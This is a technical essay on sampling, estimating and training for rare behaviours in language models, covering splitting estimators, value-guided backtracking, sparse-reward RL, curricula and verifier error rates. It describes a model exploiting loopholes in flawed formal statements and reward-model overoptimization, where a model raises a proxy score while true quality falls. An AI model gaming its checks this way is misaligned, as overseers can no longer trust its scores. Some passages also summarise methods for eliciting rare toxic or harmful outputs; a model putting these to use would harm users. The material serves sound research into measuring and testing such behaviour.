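Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, apply a related method to text. At several checkpoints, they sort the partial responses into groups and give each group about the same number of copies, however few members it had. Each response carries a weight that corrects for this copying. If 2 of 100 equally weighted partial responses fall into a promising group, their combined weight is 0.02, and 50 copies would carry a weight of 0.0004 each. The total weight of the hits at the end is an unbiased estimate of $p$, whatever sorting rule they use.

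The sorting rule affects how accurate the estimate is. In one test, a small model continued a children's story, and the target was a toxic continuation, which had a base probability of about $1.2 \times 10^{-5}$. When Liu and colleagues sorted partial stories by the toxicity classifier that defines the target, the method was only 0.38 times as efficient as plain sampling. The classifier measures how toxic a text already is, which early in a story barely predicts how it will end. Sorting by the model's internal activations first, and by the classifier later, raised the efficiency to 2.16 times that of plain sampling.

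These figures compare the accuracy of probability estimates, and the method looks much better at finding hits. With a budget of 14,336 samples, plain sampling would find at least one toxic story about 16% of the time. Even when guided by the classifier alone, the method returned a zero estimate in only about 6% of runs, so it found a hit in about 94%. Hits that descend from a few shared beginnings are poor evidence about $p$, but they are enough for a user who needs only one hit.

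Splitting still needs a score that distinguishes partial responses that are close to the desired behavior from those that are unlikely to reach it. According to *SCARCE* (2026), existing methods leave the choice of score to an analyst, and building useful intermediate events automatically remains an open question. For a proof, the score might be the number of open subgoals, but many behaviors have no obvious score.

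### How errors accumulate with length

Even a good process verifier makes mistakes, and these accumulate over a long response. Suppose the check in the ten-step proof wrongly accepts 1% of bad steps. An accepted step is then right about 92% of the time, and a finished proof about 42% of the time, so a final check and a restart or two are usually enough. With 100 such steps, only about one finished proof in 5,500 is right. The number of runs needed still grows exponentially with length, but by 9% per step instead of tenfold.

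Rohatgi and colleagues use a three-letter example to show how small errors can distort the output even when every response is a hit. A base model writes the letters a, b and c at random, and the target is any text without a c. The true value of a partial text of $h$ letters is $(2/3)^{H-h}$ if it has no c, where $H$ is the full length, and zero otherwise. Suppose the learned value function is correct except that it overestimates by 10% whenever the latest letter is an a. The guided sampler still never writes a c, but it picks the letter a with probability 1.1/2.1, or 52.4%, instead of 50%.

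In a text of 100 letters, this adds between two and three extra a's, well within normal variation. In a text of 10,000 letters, it adds about 240, nearly five standard deviations. An event's probability under the sampler can differ from its probability under the target by as much as about 19 percentage points at 100 letters, 55 at 1,000 and 98 at 10,000. The error is harmless to someone who wants any text without a c, but the sampler no longer draws from the intended distribution.

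In the second example, errors in the learned value function remove its guidance altogether. A base model writes random bits, the target favors ones, and the value function always ignores the latest bit. Each estimate is within a factor of two of the truth, but all candidates for the next bit receive the same score. The sampler therefore writes ones half the time, like the base model, when the target would have them 73% of the time.

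*On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling* (2026) gives a general lower bound on sampling time. It measures the error $\varepsilon$ at each step as how far the estimate for a partial response departs from the average of the estimates one token later. In the worst case, any sampler for responses of length $T$ needs time that grows as $(1+\varepsilon)^{2T/3}$. Over 1,000 steps, this factor is more than $10^{27}$ for an error of 10% and about two for an error of 0.1%. The error has to shrink roughly in proportion to $1/T$ to avoid exponential growth, so longer responses require more accurate process verifiers.

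### What backtracking repairs

Both of Rohatgi and colleagues' examples describe a sampler that can never take back a token. Botta and colleagues had already tried letting it erase the last few tokens when a learned process verifier rejected the text, and found that this improved accuracy and efficiency. Rohatgi and colleagues turned the idea into an algorithm with guarantees, called VGB. It treats all partial responses as a tree and moves through it at random. From its current position, it can add a token, with a weight equal to the token's base probability times the estimated value of the longer response. It can also erase the latest token, with a weight equal to the estimated value of the current response. (Half the time it stays where it is, which simplifies the mathematics.)

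With exact values, the weights for adding a token sum to the weight for erasing one, so the walk goes forward and backward equally often. An estimate that is too high makes the walk more likely to move to a partial response, but also more likely to leave it by erasing. In the three-letter example, the walk moves to texts that end in *a* too often. When it leaves a text, it erases the last letter 51% of the time if that letter is an *a* and 49% if it is a *b*. In the long run, the errors cancel exactly at the finished responses, provided that the final verifier is exact. In the second example, the late estimate still shows that the previous bit was a poor choice, and the walk can go back and replace it.

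The strongest guarantee assumes an exact verifier for finished responses and a learned value function that is within a factor of $1+\varepsilon$ of the truth for every partial response. The number of moves grows roughly as $H^2(1+\varepsilon)^4$. For $H = 100$ tokens and estimates within a factor of two, this is 160,000 moves before constants and logarithmic factors. The walk may stop on an unfinished response, so the system has to run it repeatedly, which raises the total to about $H^3$, or $H^2$ with a small modification. Both are far below a sequence-level coverage that grows exponentially with $H$. Golowich, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reject, Resample, Repeat*, study sequential Monte Carlo in a similar framework and find conditions under which it also has guarantees, and a fundamental limit on all methods of its kind.

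This does not contradict the exponential lower bound, because the two results use different measures of error. One-step errors of 10% can compound into an estimate that is wrong by a factor of $1.1^{100}$, or about 14,000, at the start of a 100-token response. VGB's assumption excludes such estimates. The assumption is hard to satisfy for rare behaviors, because the value function must distinguish a chance of one in a million from one in ten million, and must assign zero to every partial response that cannot lead to the behavior.

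Rohatgi and colleagues also prove a weaker guarantee that holds without an exact final verifier and requires the estimates to be accurate only on average. The number of moves then grows as $H^5$, and the walk gives most of the target's responses a probability not too far below the intended one. But the average is over partial responses from the target, which a learner rarely sees when the target is rare. The paper also shows that a small average error on the base model's own responses is not enough for any efficient algorithm.

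So far, experiments with real language models have tested behaviors much less rare than these theorems allow. In one experiment, a 500-million-parameter model wrote 32-token sentences without the letter e, and a second model judged VGB's sentences more coherent than those from plain tokenwise filtering. VGB generally used more computation than the simpler methods. Rohatgi and colleagues leave open when ordinary training produces a value function good enough for their guarantees.

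### Changing what the model samples from

A user can also avoid a small $p$ without training the model by changing the distribution that the samples come from. The simplest way is to write a better prompt, such as one that asks for the behavior directly or includes an example of it. Someone with access to the model's internals can use a steering vector, a fixed direction added to the model's activations as it generates text.

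The $1/p$ law still holds after such a change, but with a different $p$. If the original prompt produces the behavior once in a million draws and a new one produces it once in a hundred, the average wait falls from a million draws to 100. By the $Np$ bound, selecting among $N$ draws from the new prompt returns a hit with probability at most $N/100$. The KL divergence to a distribution that always shows the behavior falls from 13.8 nats to 4.6.

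Changing the prompt also changes the distribution of hits. This doesn't affect whether a proof is valid, but anyone studying how the model fails under the original prompt has to correct for it. The standard correction, importance sampling, works poorly if the new prompt makes some kinds of hits common and leaves others almost impossible.

Finding the right prompt can itself take a lot of sampling. A prompt that raises $p$ from $10^{-8}$ to $10^{-6}$ makes the behavior a hundred times as likely, but 1,000 draws from either prompt will almost certainly contain no hits, so a user who only counts hits cannot tell which one is better. Steering vectors have a similar problem when developers build them from examples of the behavior. One recent method of this kind made sampling 10 to 20 times as efficient for harmful outputs with probabilities around $10^{-4}$, but Yang and colleagues note that it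 depends on such examples and that obtaining them can be a rare-event problem too. *PosteriorBench* (2026), a benchmark for methods that sample rare behaviors, likewise finds that most of these methods rely on generating many responses before they observe the behavior, though some have a language model write candidate prompts. The search is much easier if the user already knows what makes the behavior likely. In the extreme case, a prompt that contains the finished proof raises $p$ to nearly 1, but the user must already have the proof to write it.

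Search can also improve the prompt gradually by adding the best responses so far to it and asking the model for something better. Suppose $p$ starts at one in a million and rises tenfold after each round of 1,000 draws. The expected number of hits is 0.001 in the first round, 0.01 in the second, 0.1 in the third and 1 in the fourth, so 4,000 draws yield about one hit on average, where sampling from a fixed prompt would need a million. The $Np$ bound holds within every round, and the savings come from the rise in $p$ between rounds. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) applies the same principle, using splitting to move from prompts that elicit mild misbehavior to prompts that elicit severe cases. Like repeated distillation and multilevel splitting, this search needs a verifier that can rank misses.

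## The view that training pays the same cost as sampling

With a verifier that can only accept or reject, reinforcement learning needs as many draws as rejection sampling to get its first hit. It makes a model more likely to repeat responses that scored well, so the model has to produce a hit before training can make hits more common. People who hold this view conclude that training still requires the 1/p draws, but at an earlier stage. The number of draws falls only if information comes from another source, such as human solutions.

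### Batches without a hit

Developers often train against a verifier with GRPO (group relative policy optimization) or a variant of it. The algorithm draws $n$ responses to a prompt, and the verifier gives each a reward $r_i$ of 1 or 0. Each response then gets an advantage, its reward minus the group's average:

$$A_i = r_i - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} r_j.$$

In its simplest form, the algorithm moves the weights in the direction

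$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} A_i \,\nabla \ln \pi(y_i \mid x),$$

which makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. In a group of eight with one hit, the hit has an advantage of 7/8 and each miss has −1/8. If all eight miss, every advantage is zero and the prompt contributes nothing to the update. Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026), in *POPE*, point out that adding more problems to each batch does not help, and neither does training for longer.

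When $p$ is small, a group of $n$ draws contains a hit with probability of about $np$. With $p = 10^{-4}$ and groups of eight, the first useful group comes after 1,250 groups on average, or 10,000 draws. Larger groups contain a hit more often but take proportionally more draws, so getting a useful group still takes about $1/p$ draws on average.

It might seem that the model could learn from its misses by avoiding them. But the exact gradient of the success rate is

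$$\nabla p = p \;\mathbb{E}\left[\nabla \ln \pi(y \mid x) \mid y \in B\right],$$

an average over hits, scaled down by $p$. Giving misses −1 and hits 0 leaves this expected update unchanged, because $\nabla \ln \pi$ averages to zero over the model's own responses. Until a hit appears, penalizing misses mostly adds noise.

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioner's account of reinforcement learning, describes a run whose reward stayed at 0.000 for 156 steps because every response in every group failed. It recommends using an easier task, increasing the difficulty gradually, and checking before training that some groups contain both successes and failures.

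Zero-signal groups are common in practice. Qu and colleagues drew 32 responses per problem from Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a 4-billion-parameter model, on a large set of math problems, and fewer than half of the problems got a correct response. *Cog-DRIFT* (2026) defines a problem as hard if 64 draws all fail, and describes plain training on such problems as wasted computation. But $p$ may not be tiny for these problems. By the confidence limit given earlier, the base probability could still be as high as 9% after 32 misses and 4.6% after 64.

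Qu and colleagues built their own set of hard problems from those with no correct solution in 128 attempts. The base model still solved 0.57% of attempts on this set, or about one in 175, when they later measured it. Ordinary reinforcement learning on these problems alone raised this to 13.6%. Successes at the initial rate were frequent enough for training to find and reinforce them, but waiting for a one-in-a-billion behavior to appear would be impractical.

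Qu and colleagues tried three ways of encouraging the model to vary its responses: a bonus for randomness, looser limits on how strongly a rare success can change the model, and an objective that rewards pass@k directly. None made more of the hard problems solvable than standard training did, and the first two made the model's output increasingly random.

### How much a pass or fail can teach

Information theory gives another way to express the problem. A pass-or-fail reward is most informative when its outcome is hardest to predict. With success rate $p$, it carries on average at most

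$$-p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits.

| Success rate $p$ | Bits per graded attempt | Attempts per bit | Bits from one demonstration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| $10^{-2}$ | 0.081 | 12 | 6.6 |
| $10^{-5}$ | 0.00018 | 5,500 | 16.6 |

The last column gives $\log_2(1/p)$, the information in being shown a correct answer to which the model had given probability $p$. As the answer becomes rarer, a demonstration provides more information and a graded attempt provides less. A correct answer that the model samples itself carries as many bits as a demonstration, but it occurs only once in $1/p$ attempts on average.

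Whether a demonstration is more informative than a grade depends on how many answers are possible. On a yes-or-no question, a grade reveals the right answer, so the two are equally informative. When there are many ways to be wrong, a demonstration is more informative.

Oxford AIGI's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) accounts for the length of each attempt. In pretraining, a model gets up to 16 bits of information from each token, and about 3 bits once training is well underway. In reinforcement learning on long reasoning problems, it generates more than 10,000 tokens before it gets at most one bit. For agents on the longest tasks, the estimate is less than one bit per million tokens. The reinforcement learning figures assume a success rate of 50%, the best case. At a success rate of $10^{-5}$ with 10,000 tokens per attempt, one bit takes about 55 million tokens.

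Reinforcement learning can take a model from occasional to nearly certain success at a task within a few hundred or a few thousand steps, though on these numbers it should hardly work. One explanation is that the few bits in a reward are about whether the response succeeded, while most of the information in next-token prediction concerns wording that has little to do with success. Fine-tuning on a model's own successful responses provides more bits per token but usually does worse than reinforcement learning, so the number of bits can't be all that matters. Oxford AIGI also warns that the bit counts are only upper limits and that a fact about success can be worth more than the exact wording of a hasty online comment.

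This explains why reinforcement learning works well once some attempts succeed. It does not help with very rare behaviors, because if no attempt succeeds, there are no well-aimed bits to learn from. The explanation depends on earlier training having already raised the success rate to a nontrivial level.

### Whether better exploration can avoid the wait

Reinforcement learning changes the model between draws, so the $Np$ bound does not apply to it, and it might find hits sooner by steering the model toward promising kinds of responses. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025) prove in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* that such steering does not help in the worst case.

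In this setting, the learner must find a policy close to the best one under KL-constrained reinforcement learning, where a parameter $\beta$ sets the penalty for moving away from the base model. Each candidate policy multiplies the base probability of each response by $e^{\langle\theta,\phi(x,y)\rangle/\beta}$ and rescales the results to sum to 1. The vector $\phi(x,y)$ contains $d$ numerical features of the response, and the learner must find the weights $\theta$. It can sample from the base model or any other policy in this family, and it can query the reward of any response it has sampled. The sequence-level coverage $C$ is here the largest factor by which the best policy raises any response's probability relative to the base model.

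For rewards between 0 and 1, the theorem says that a learner either asks for rewards at least one eighth as many times as there are possible responses, or needs at least on the order of

$$\min\left\{e^{\beta^2 d/2},\; e^{1/(2\beta)},\; C\right\}$$

draws. The proof hides a single good response that the base model rarely writes. The learner can search for the right weights, which takes exponentially many draws in the number of features, or it can draw about $C$ responses until the hidden one turns up.

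The middle term reflects the KL penalty. With rewards of at most 1, the best policy cannot raise any probability by more than a factor of $e^{1/\beta}$. If $\beta$ is 0.1, this factor is 22,000, and a one-in-a-billion behavior remains rarer than one in 45,000 even after perfect training. Making it common requires a $\beta$ of about 0.05 or less. At 0.05 the middle term is also about 22,000, far below the billion draws rejection sampling would take, so the theorem guarantees a smaller minimum than the $Np$ bound does.

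Several assumptions limit how far the theorem applies to real models. The policies are linear in fixed features, which is like training only the last layer of a network. The learner sees features only for responses it has sampled, and the theorem is about a worst case with a single prompt. It therefore does not cover a learner that practices on easier prompts, reads a solution, or receives a score for partial progress.

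The theorem also counts draws and reward queries separately. In Foster and colleagues' algorithm, the number of draws depends on coverage, but the number of reward queries does not. The algorithm draws many responses and requests rewards only for those whose features differ enough from those of earlier responses. This would help when the verifier is a slow simulation or a human expert. Under a further assumption about the best policy, they replace sequence-level coverage with action-level coverage by exploring one step at a time.

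A related result concerns learning across many prompts. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026), in *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, study linear models in which every prompt has exactly one correct response. Suppose the base model gives that response a probability of at least $\alpha$ on nearly all prompts. Ignoring logarithmic factors, bringing the error rate down to $\varepsilon$ takes about

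$$\frac{1}{\gamma^2}\left(\frac{1}{\alpha} + \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\right)$$

reward queries, where $\gamma$ measures how clearly the features separate the correct next token from the others. The model first tries each prompt itself and goes back to sampling the base model when it fails. It needs about $1/\gamma^2$ such lessons, at up to $1/\alpha$ draws each. With $\gamma = 0.1$ and $\alpha = 10^{-4}$, that is 100 lessons and about a million draws.

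They also prove that no algorithm of this type does substantially better in the worst case. If the base model does no better than random guessing on some prompts, learning those prompts can take on the order of $V^H$ queries for a vocabulary of $V$ tokens and responses of length $H$. A process verifier that checks every token reduces this to about $VH$, for the same reason that tokenwise rejection sampling needs few samples.

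### The break-even point when hits come from sampling

If the $k$ hits that training needs have to come from rejection sampling, the training cost $T$ is about $k/p$ draws, and the earlier break-even formula becomes

$$n = \frac{k}{1 - p/h} \approx k.$$

The base probability hardly matters, as in the earlier example with 1,000 hits. The table also shows the cost of sampling, assuming each draw costs a tenth of a cent and the trained policy succeeds half the time ($h = 0.5$).

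| Base probability $p$ | Cost of the first hit | Cost of 1,000 hits | Uses to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{-2}$ | $0.10 | $100 | 1,020 |
| $10^{-4}$ | $10 | $10,000 | 1,000 |
| $10^{-6}$ | $1,000 | $1 million | 1,000 |
| $10^{-9}$ | $1 million | $1 billion | 1,000 |

The behavior's rarity therefore determines whether the developer has enough compute to get the first hits, and the expected number of uses determines whether training is worthwhile. A developer with enough compute to sample a one-in-a-million behavior 1,000 times can also train for it, but one who can't sample it even once gains nothing from the option of training. Computing the weight updates also adds to $T$, but this matters little when $p$ is small.

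A developer may also be able to use the training hits directly. If a company needs 5,000 rare proofs, it can deliver the first 1,000 it samples and also train on them. Training then takes no extra draws, and the remaining 4,000 proofs take about two draws each.

The calculation assumes that $p$ stays fixed while the developer collects the hits. Reinforcement learning updates the model as it goes, so later hits come sooner. If every hit multiplies $p$ by a factor $g$, the expected total is

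$$\frac{1}{p}\left(1 + \frac{1}{g} + \frac{1}{g^2} + \dots\right) = \frac{1}{p}\cdot\frac{g}{g-1}$$

draws. If each hit doubles $p$, the whole run takes $2/p$ draws, half of them spent on the first hit, and training breaks even after about two uses. If each hit raises $p$ by 1%, it takes $101/p$ draws. The proponents of training are right that it can pay off very quickly, but no value of $g$ brings the total below $1/p$.

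For some problems, no practical number of hits seems to be enough for a model to learn them. *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models* (2026) describes training problems that a model failed to learn although it sometimes solved them. To test whether the model had too few hits to learn from, the experimenters drew extra responses and replayed earlier hits, so that each problem had the same number of hits in every batch. The difference between learnable and unlearnable problems remained. Correct responses to the unlearnable problems were not necessarily improbable under the base model, so $p$ alone does not determine $k$.

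### The reachability barrier

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Agentic Policy from Action Guidance*, examine where in a long task the chance of success disappears. They study agents that search the web over many steps. For each situation $s$, they define $\Psi(s)$ as the highest success rate that any policy could achieve from there. They then average $\Psi$ over the situations that the actual policy reaches at step $t$:

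$$M_t = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\Psi(s_t)].$$

The policy's overall success rate cannot exceed $M$ at the end of the task. A reachability barrier is a short stretch of steps over which $M$ falls sharply. Since $\Psi$ is calculated for the best possible continuation, $M$ falls only when the agent makes a mistake that even a perfect policy could not reliably repair, perhaps because too few steps are left.

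To look for barriers, Ji and colleagues gave a model a list of correct actions to follow. At different points, they removed the list and let the model make 32 attempts to finish alone. On easy tasks, it sometimes succeeded from early points. On harder tasks, all 32 attempts failed until the model had followed the list past a certain stretch, after which some succeeded.

They call such failures structural and argue that drawing larger groups cannot help. That is strictly true only if the model has no chance of crossing the barrier. If it crosses once in a million attempts, a million draws will usually be enough, though few developers could draw that many for every task. A model with a 2% success rate would also fail 32 times in a row about 52% of the time ($0.98^{32}$), so the test by itself does not distinguish a barrier from bad luck.

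The choice of remedy still depends on where the rarity arises. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) separates behaviors that would appear whole in a large enough sample from those that depend on a series of unlikely or unstable intermediate states. For the second kind, it recommends search, rewards for useful steps, and tools that bring in new information. Partial checks help less when the barrier is confined to one narrow point, where the agent mainly needs a hint about what to do.

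### Demonstrations and mid-training

The most direct way to raise $p$ is to show the model examples of the desired behavior. Developers increasingly do this in mid-training, a stage between general pretraining and reinforcement learning in which the model learns to predict text similar to those examples. Like a better prompt, mid-training reduces the number of samples needed to get the first success. The information comes from the people or models that wrote the text, and the developer pays for that text instead of for more samples.

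Training on demonstrations can also make a model worse at other problems. Qu and colleagues fine-tuned their model on complete human solutions to the hard problems. Its success rate on those problems rose from 0.57% to 2% of attempts, but its score on AIME 2025, a high-school math competition, fell from 48% to 34%. They attribute the drop to the difference between how people write up solutions and how the model reasons. Developers therefore need demonstrations that the model can build on, and these are expensive to produce for long reasoning.

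### Partial credit

A verifier that scores partial success can give a training signal before the first full success if the responses in a group receive different scores. *RLVP* (2026) reports that a 30-billion-parameter model got no such variation on software repair, because all 156 attempts received zero partial credit. A 4-billion-parameter model could reach the intermediate stages of a chained task, and it scored 0.34 when trained with partial credit, compared with 0.01 when trained with rewards only for the final outcome. A developer can check in advance whether scores vary by scoring a few responses from the base model.

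Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, show that a method designed to reward intermediate steps can still fail. Their task is to find a path through a star-shaped graph with ten branches of ten nodes each. A 1.5-billion-parameter model never solved it. The method scores a step by how much it changes the success rate of further attempts from that point. All of those attempts failed, so every step scored zero.

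They then let a stronger model make the further attempts. About half the steps received a nonzero score, but the model in training still learned nothing useful and often repeated the same characters. Prakash and Buvanesh suspect that the two models were too different for the stronger model's progress to guide the weaker one. Giving useful partial credit therefore requires knowing which failures are close to success for the particular model being trained.

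### Easier problems first

Adding easier graphs to the training data did work on the graph task. When half the examples had five branches of five nodes, ordinary reinforcement learning eventually solved the larger graphs too. A model trained only on the smaller graphs got about 65% of the larger ones right, although the base model had solved none. That training raised $p$ from near zero without a single success on the target task, which the fixed-$p$ calculation does not allow for.

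With a series of such stages, the number of draws needed can grow roughly in proportion to the number of stages instead of exponentially. Suppose a task has a base probability of one in a million, and six stages of increasing difficulty lead up to it. If training on each stage gives the model a 10% success rate on the next, and each stage needs 1,000 successes, the series takes 60,000 draws. Collecting 1,000 successes on the final task directly would take a billion draws.

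The designer has to supply the right stages. Graphs with two branches of five nodes did not help, because the model learned to explore only two branches before answering. Graphs with five branches of two nodes also did not help, because the model could solve them just by looking up a neighbor. A mixture of all the sizes worked, so a designer who is unsure which examples will transfer can include several kinds.

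Qu and colleagues found that easier problems can also hold training back. They trained a model on 256 hard math problems alone and then with easy ones added. Success on the hard problems fell from 13.6% of attempts to 8.2% with 256 easy problems added, and to 2.2% with about 1,000. They attribute this to ray interference, the tendency of training to keep improving what already earns reward at the expense of everything else.

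The size of the gradients makes this plausible. In the simplest model, where training adjusts one number that sets the log-odds of success on a problem, the gradient is $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the success rate. The gradient is about 37 times as large for a problem with a 30% success rate as for one with a 0.57% success rate.

The two findings conflict less than they appear to, because the small and large graphs require the same procedure, while the easy and hard math problems may have little in common. In a test with only one easy and one hard problem, Qu and colleagues found that the model learned the hard problem slightly faster when the easy one was closely related, and much more slowly when it was unrelated. *Cog-DRIFT* keeps the problems related by rewriting the hard problems themselves in easier formats.

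### Starting from part of a solution

Qu and colleagues' method, POPE (privileged on-policy exploration), uses human solutions without training the model to imitate them. For each hard problem, it tries opening sections of the solution, varying their length, and keeps the shortest from which the base model reaches a correct answer at least once. If none works, it uses a random opening section shorter than a quarter of the solution. The prompt then contains the problem, the partial solution and an instruction to continue from it. Reinforcement learning runs on an equal mixture of these guided prompts and the original ones, so the model also trains on the problems without help.

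The percentages below are pass@1 and pass@16 on the hard problems used in training, and pass@1 on HMMT 2025, a difficult math competition that was not part of the training.

| Training | Hard, one draw | Hard, 16 draws | HMMT, one draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 0.6 | 7.4 | 29.1 |
| Hard problems | 13.6 | 32.9 | 31.0 |
| Hard problems, POPE | 15.5 | 42.5 | 37.8 |
| Hard and 1,000 easy problems | 2.2 | 25.1 | 37.0 |
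| Hard and 1,000 easy problems, POPE | 14.0 | 36.4 | 40.5 |
| Fine-tuning on partial solutions with sampled correct endings | 5.1 | 24.5 | 30.1 |

POPE helped most when easy problems would otherwise have dominated training. The method in the last row started from the same partial solutions but fine-tuned the model on those solutions once completed. It did much worse than reinforcement learning on the hard problems without help.

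Practice with a partial solution does not obviously help a model that must later work without one. In the ten-step proof, where each step has a 10% chance of success, a model given the first seven steps succeeds once in 1,000 attempts instead of once in ten billion. Training can make the last three steps reliable, but a model that has learned only those still has to find the first seven alone, which works once in ten million attempts. For the model to solve the whole proof reliably, the guided practice must also make the early steps more likely.

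Qu and colleagues think this happens because reasoning models revisit earlier steps as they work, so guided attempts include practice at situations closer to the start. To test this, they told the model not to repeat or refer to the partial solution. Success with guidance rose, but success without it fell, as their explanation predicts.

Ji and colleagues apply a similar idea to web agents. They add a list of correct actions to the prompt only if every unguided attempt in a group fails, and search for the shortest list that produces a successful attempt. On GAIA, a test of general assistant tasks, a 4-billion-parameter model scored 15.5% before training, 25.2% after ordinary reinforcement learning and about 36% with this guidance. The method did about as well as fine-tuning on demonstrations followed by reinforcement learning. The action lists can come from records of people using computers,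 which are easier to collect than written reasoning.

Both methods need training tasks that someone has already solved. Qu and colleagues add that a partial solution may not be enough if the model lacks the knowledge to continue it. If nobody has solved a problem, the developer has to rely on transfer from solved problems, on partial credit, or on sampling until the model first succeeds.

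## Whether verifiers stay reliable when the target is rare

Whether a developer samples or trains, a person or program has to recognize the first success. The $1/p$ calculation assumes a verifier that accepts every hit and rejects every miss. Real verifiers make mistakes, and even a small error rate matters when misses vastly outnumber hits.

### False positives among rare hits

Suppose a behavior has a base probability of one in a million, and the verifier accepts every response that shows it but also one in a thousand of those that don't. Out of a billion draws, the verifier then accepts about 1,000 responses that show the behavior and a million that don't. Rejection sampling therefore stops too early, after about 1,000 draws, and returns a response without the behavior 99.9% of the time.

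In general, let $\tau$ be the share of hits that the verifier accepts and $f$ the share of misses that it accepts, its false-positive rate. The genuine share of accepted responses is

$$\frac{\tau p}{\tau p + f(1-p)}.$$

*Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) derives the same result for $\tau = 1$ and shows that the false share of accepted responses grows as the model's success rate falls. Iyengar's *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) proves that if a system draws N responses and returns a random accepted one, its chance of returning a hit is the share of accepted responses that are hits times the chance that the verifier accepts any response. Drawing more responses raises only the second factor. For $p = 10^{-6}$ and $\tau = 1$, the chances of returning a hit are as follows.

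| Draws | No false positives | $f = 10^{-7}$ | $f = 10^{-3}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.0095% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.06% |
| 10,000 | 1% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 1 million | 63% | 61% | 0.1% |
| 10 million | almost 100% | 91% | 0.1% |

The false-positive rate $f$ therefore has to be well below $p$. If the verifier accepts all hits, 90% of accepted responses are genuine when $f = p/9$, and 99% when $f = p/99$. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) point out in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* that wrongly rejected hits do much less harm, because one can draw more samples. A verifier that rejects half the hits only doubles the number of draws needed.

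Confirming that a verifier is good enough is also hard. By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that $f$ is below $10^{-7}$ requires testing the verifier on 30 million known misses and finding that it accepts none of them.

A verifier that fails this test can still be a useful filter. With $f = 10^{-3}$, a human expert or a slow exact checker would examine about a thousand accepted responses per hit instead of a million unfiltered ones. If the verifier gives scores, the user can also raise the threshold for acceptance. A threshold that passes 1% of hits but only one miss in a billion takes 100 million draws per accepted hit, and about 91% of the responses it accepts are hits. Raising the threshold helps only if it reduces false positives by a larger factor than it reduces accepted hits.

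Verifiers tend to make the same mistakes, so checking each response several times helps less than it would if their errors were independent. With independent errors, requiring two acceptances would cut $f$ from $10^{-3}$ to $10^{-6}$, and requiring three would cut it to $10^{-9}$. Iyengar analyzed the verdicts of eight language models on 11,015 wrong answers to competition math problems and found that a third of the answers were accepted by at least six of the eight models. Taking the majority of nine calls to randomly chosen judges raised the acceptance rate for wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4%. On a set of graduate-level science questions, the same procedure cut wrong acceptances by a quarter, far less than it would have if errors were independent.

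### Error rates of real verifiers

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of verifier errors. The table combines some of its figures with Iyengar's. The last column gives the base probability at which half the accepted responses would be genuine.

| Verifier and task | Misses accepted | Hits accepted | Base probability for half genuine |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of eight language-model judges, MATH-500 | 50.7% | 93.1% | 35% |
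| A language-model verifier, MATH-500 | 33.6% | 83.8% | 29% |
| HumanEval unit tests, programs by GPT-4o | 31% | 100% | 24% |
| AceMath-7B-RM, a reward model for math | 2.0% | 60.8% | 3.2% |
| HumanEval unit tests, programs by Vicuna-7B | 1.5% | 100% | 1.5% |

In the unit-test rows, a program counts as correct if it passes a much larger set of tests that includes the original ones, so every correct program passes the originals. None of these verifiers is nearly accurate enough for a one-in-a-million behavior. But the rates are averages, so a problem with thorough tests may have a false-positive rate near zero. The wrong responses to a very hard problem may also be easier or harder to spot than those measured.

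The same unit tests accept a much larger share of GPT-4o's wrong programs than of Vicuna-7B's, presumably because a stronger model's mistakes are subtler. Stroebl and colleagues report that weaker models produce more false positives, but they measured a different quantity, the share of accepted programs that are wrong. This share is higher for weaker models because so few of their programs are right. Stroebl and colleagues conclude that some weak models cannot match a single answer from GPT-4o even with unlimited draws, because too many of their accepted programs are wrong.

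They also calculated how many draws are worthwhile if returning a wrong program does harm. For a single problem, whether sampling is worthwhile does not depend on the number of draws. If a wrong program does as much harm as a correct one does good, sampling is worthwhile only when more than half of the accepted programs are correct. Across a benchmark, sampling finds accepted programs for the easy problems early. Further draws mostly add accepted programs for hard problems, and those programs are more often wrong. On HumanEval, the best number of draws was often below ten, even ignoring the computation used.

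An exact verifier such as the Lean proof checker accepts a proof only if every step follows, so its false-positive rate is effectively zero for a correctly stated theorem. But Gupta and Joshi note that Lean verifies only the formal statement, which may not express the intended problem. An audit of five formal mathematics benchmarks reported 4,833 issues, including trivially true statements and loopholes in the surrounding software. If a flawed statement has an easy proof, a model is far more likely to find that proof than a one-in-a-million proof of the intended theorem. However, a human can check the statement once and then trust the checker for any number of draws.

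Simple rule-based checkers, which compare a final answer with a known one, mostly err by rejecting correct answers written in an unexpected format. On MATH-500, one such checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones. These checkers still accept correct answers reached by a lucky guess, which matters if the target is a sound solution and not just a correct answer.

### Overoptimizing a reward model

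A reward model gives a score instead of a pass or fail, so best-of-N can always find something that scores higher. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how true quality changes as this continues. Human ratings would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead and called its scores the gold reward. They used it to label 100,000 comparisons between responses, trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on most of these labels, and then optimized versions of GPT-3 against the proxies.

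The proxy score kept rising, but the gold score rose and then fell. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gold score followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}N} = d(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\text{and}\qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d(\alpha - \beta \ln d),$$

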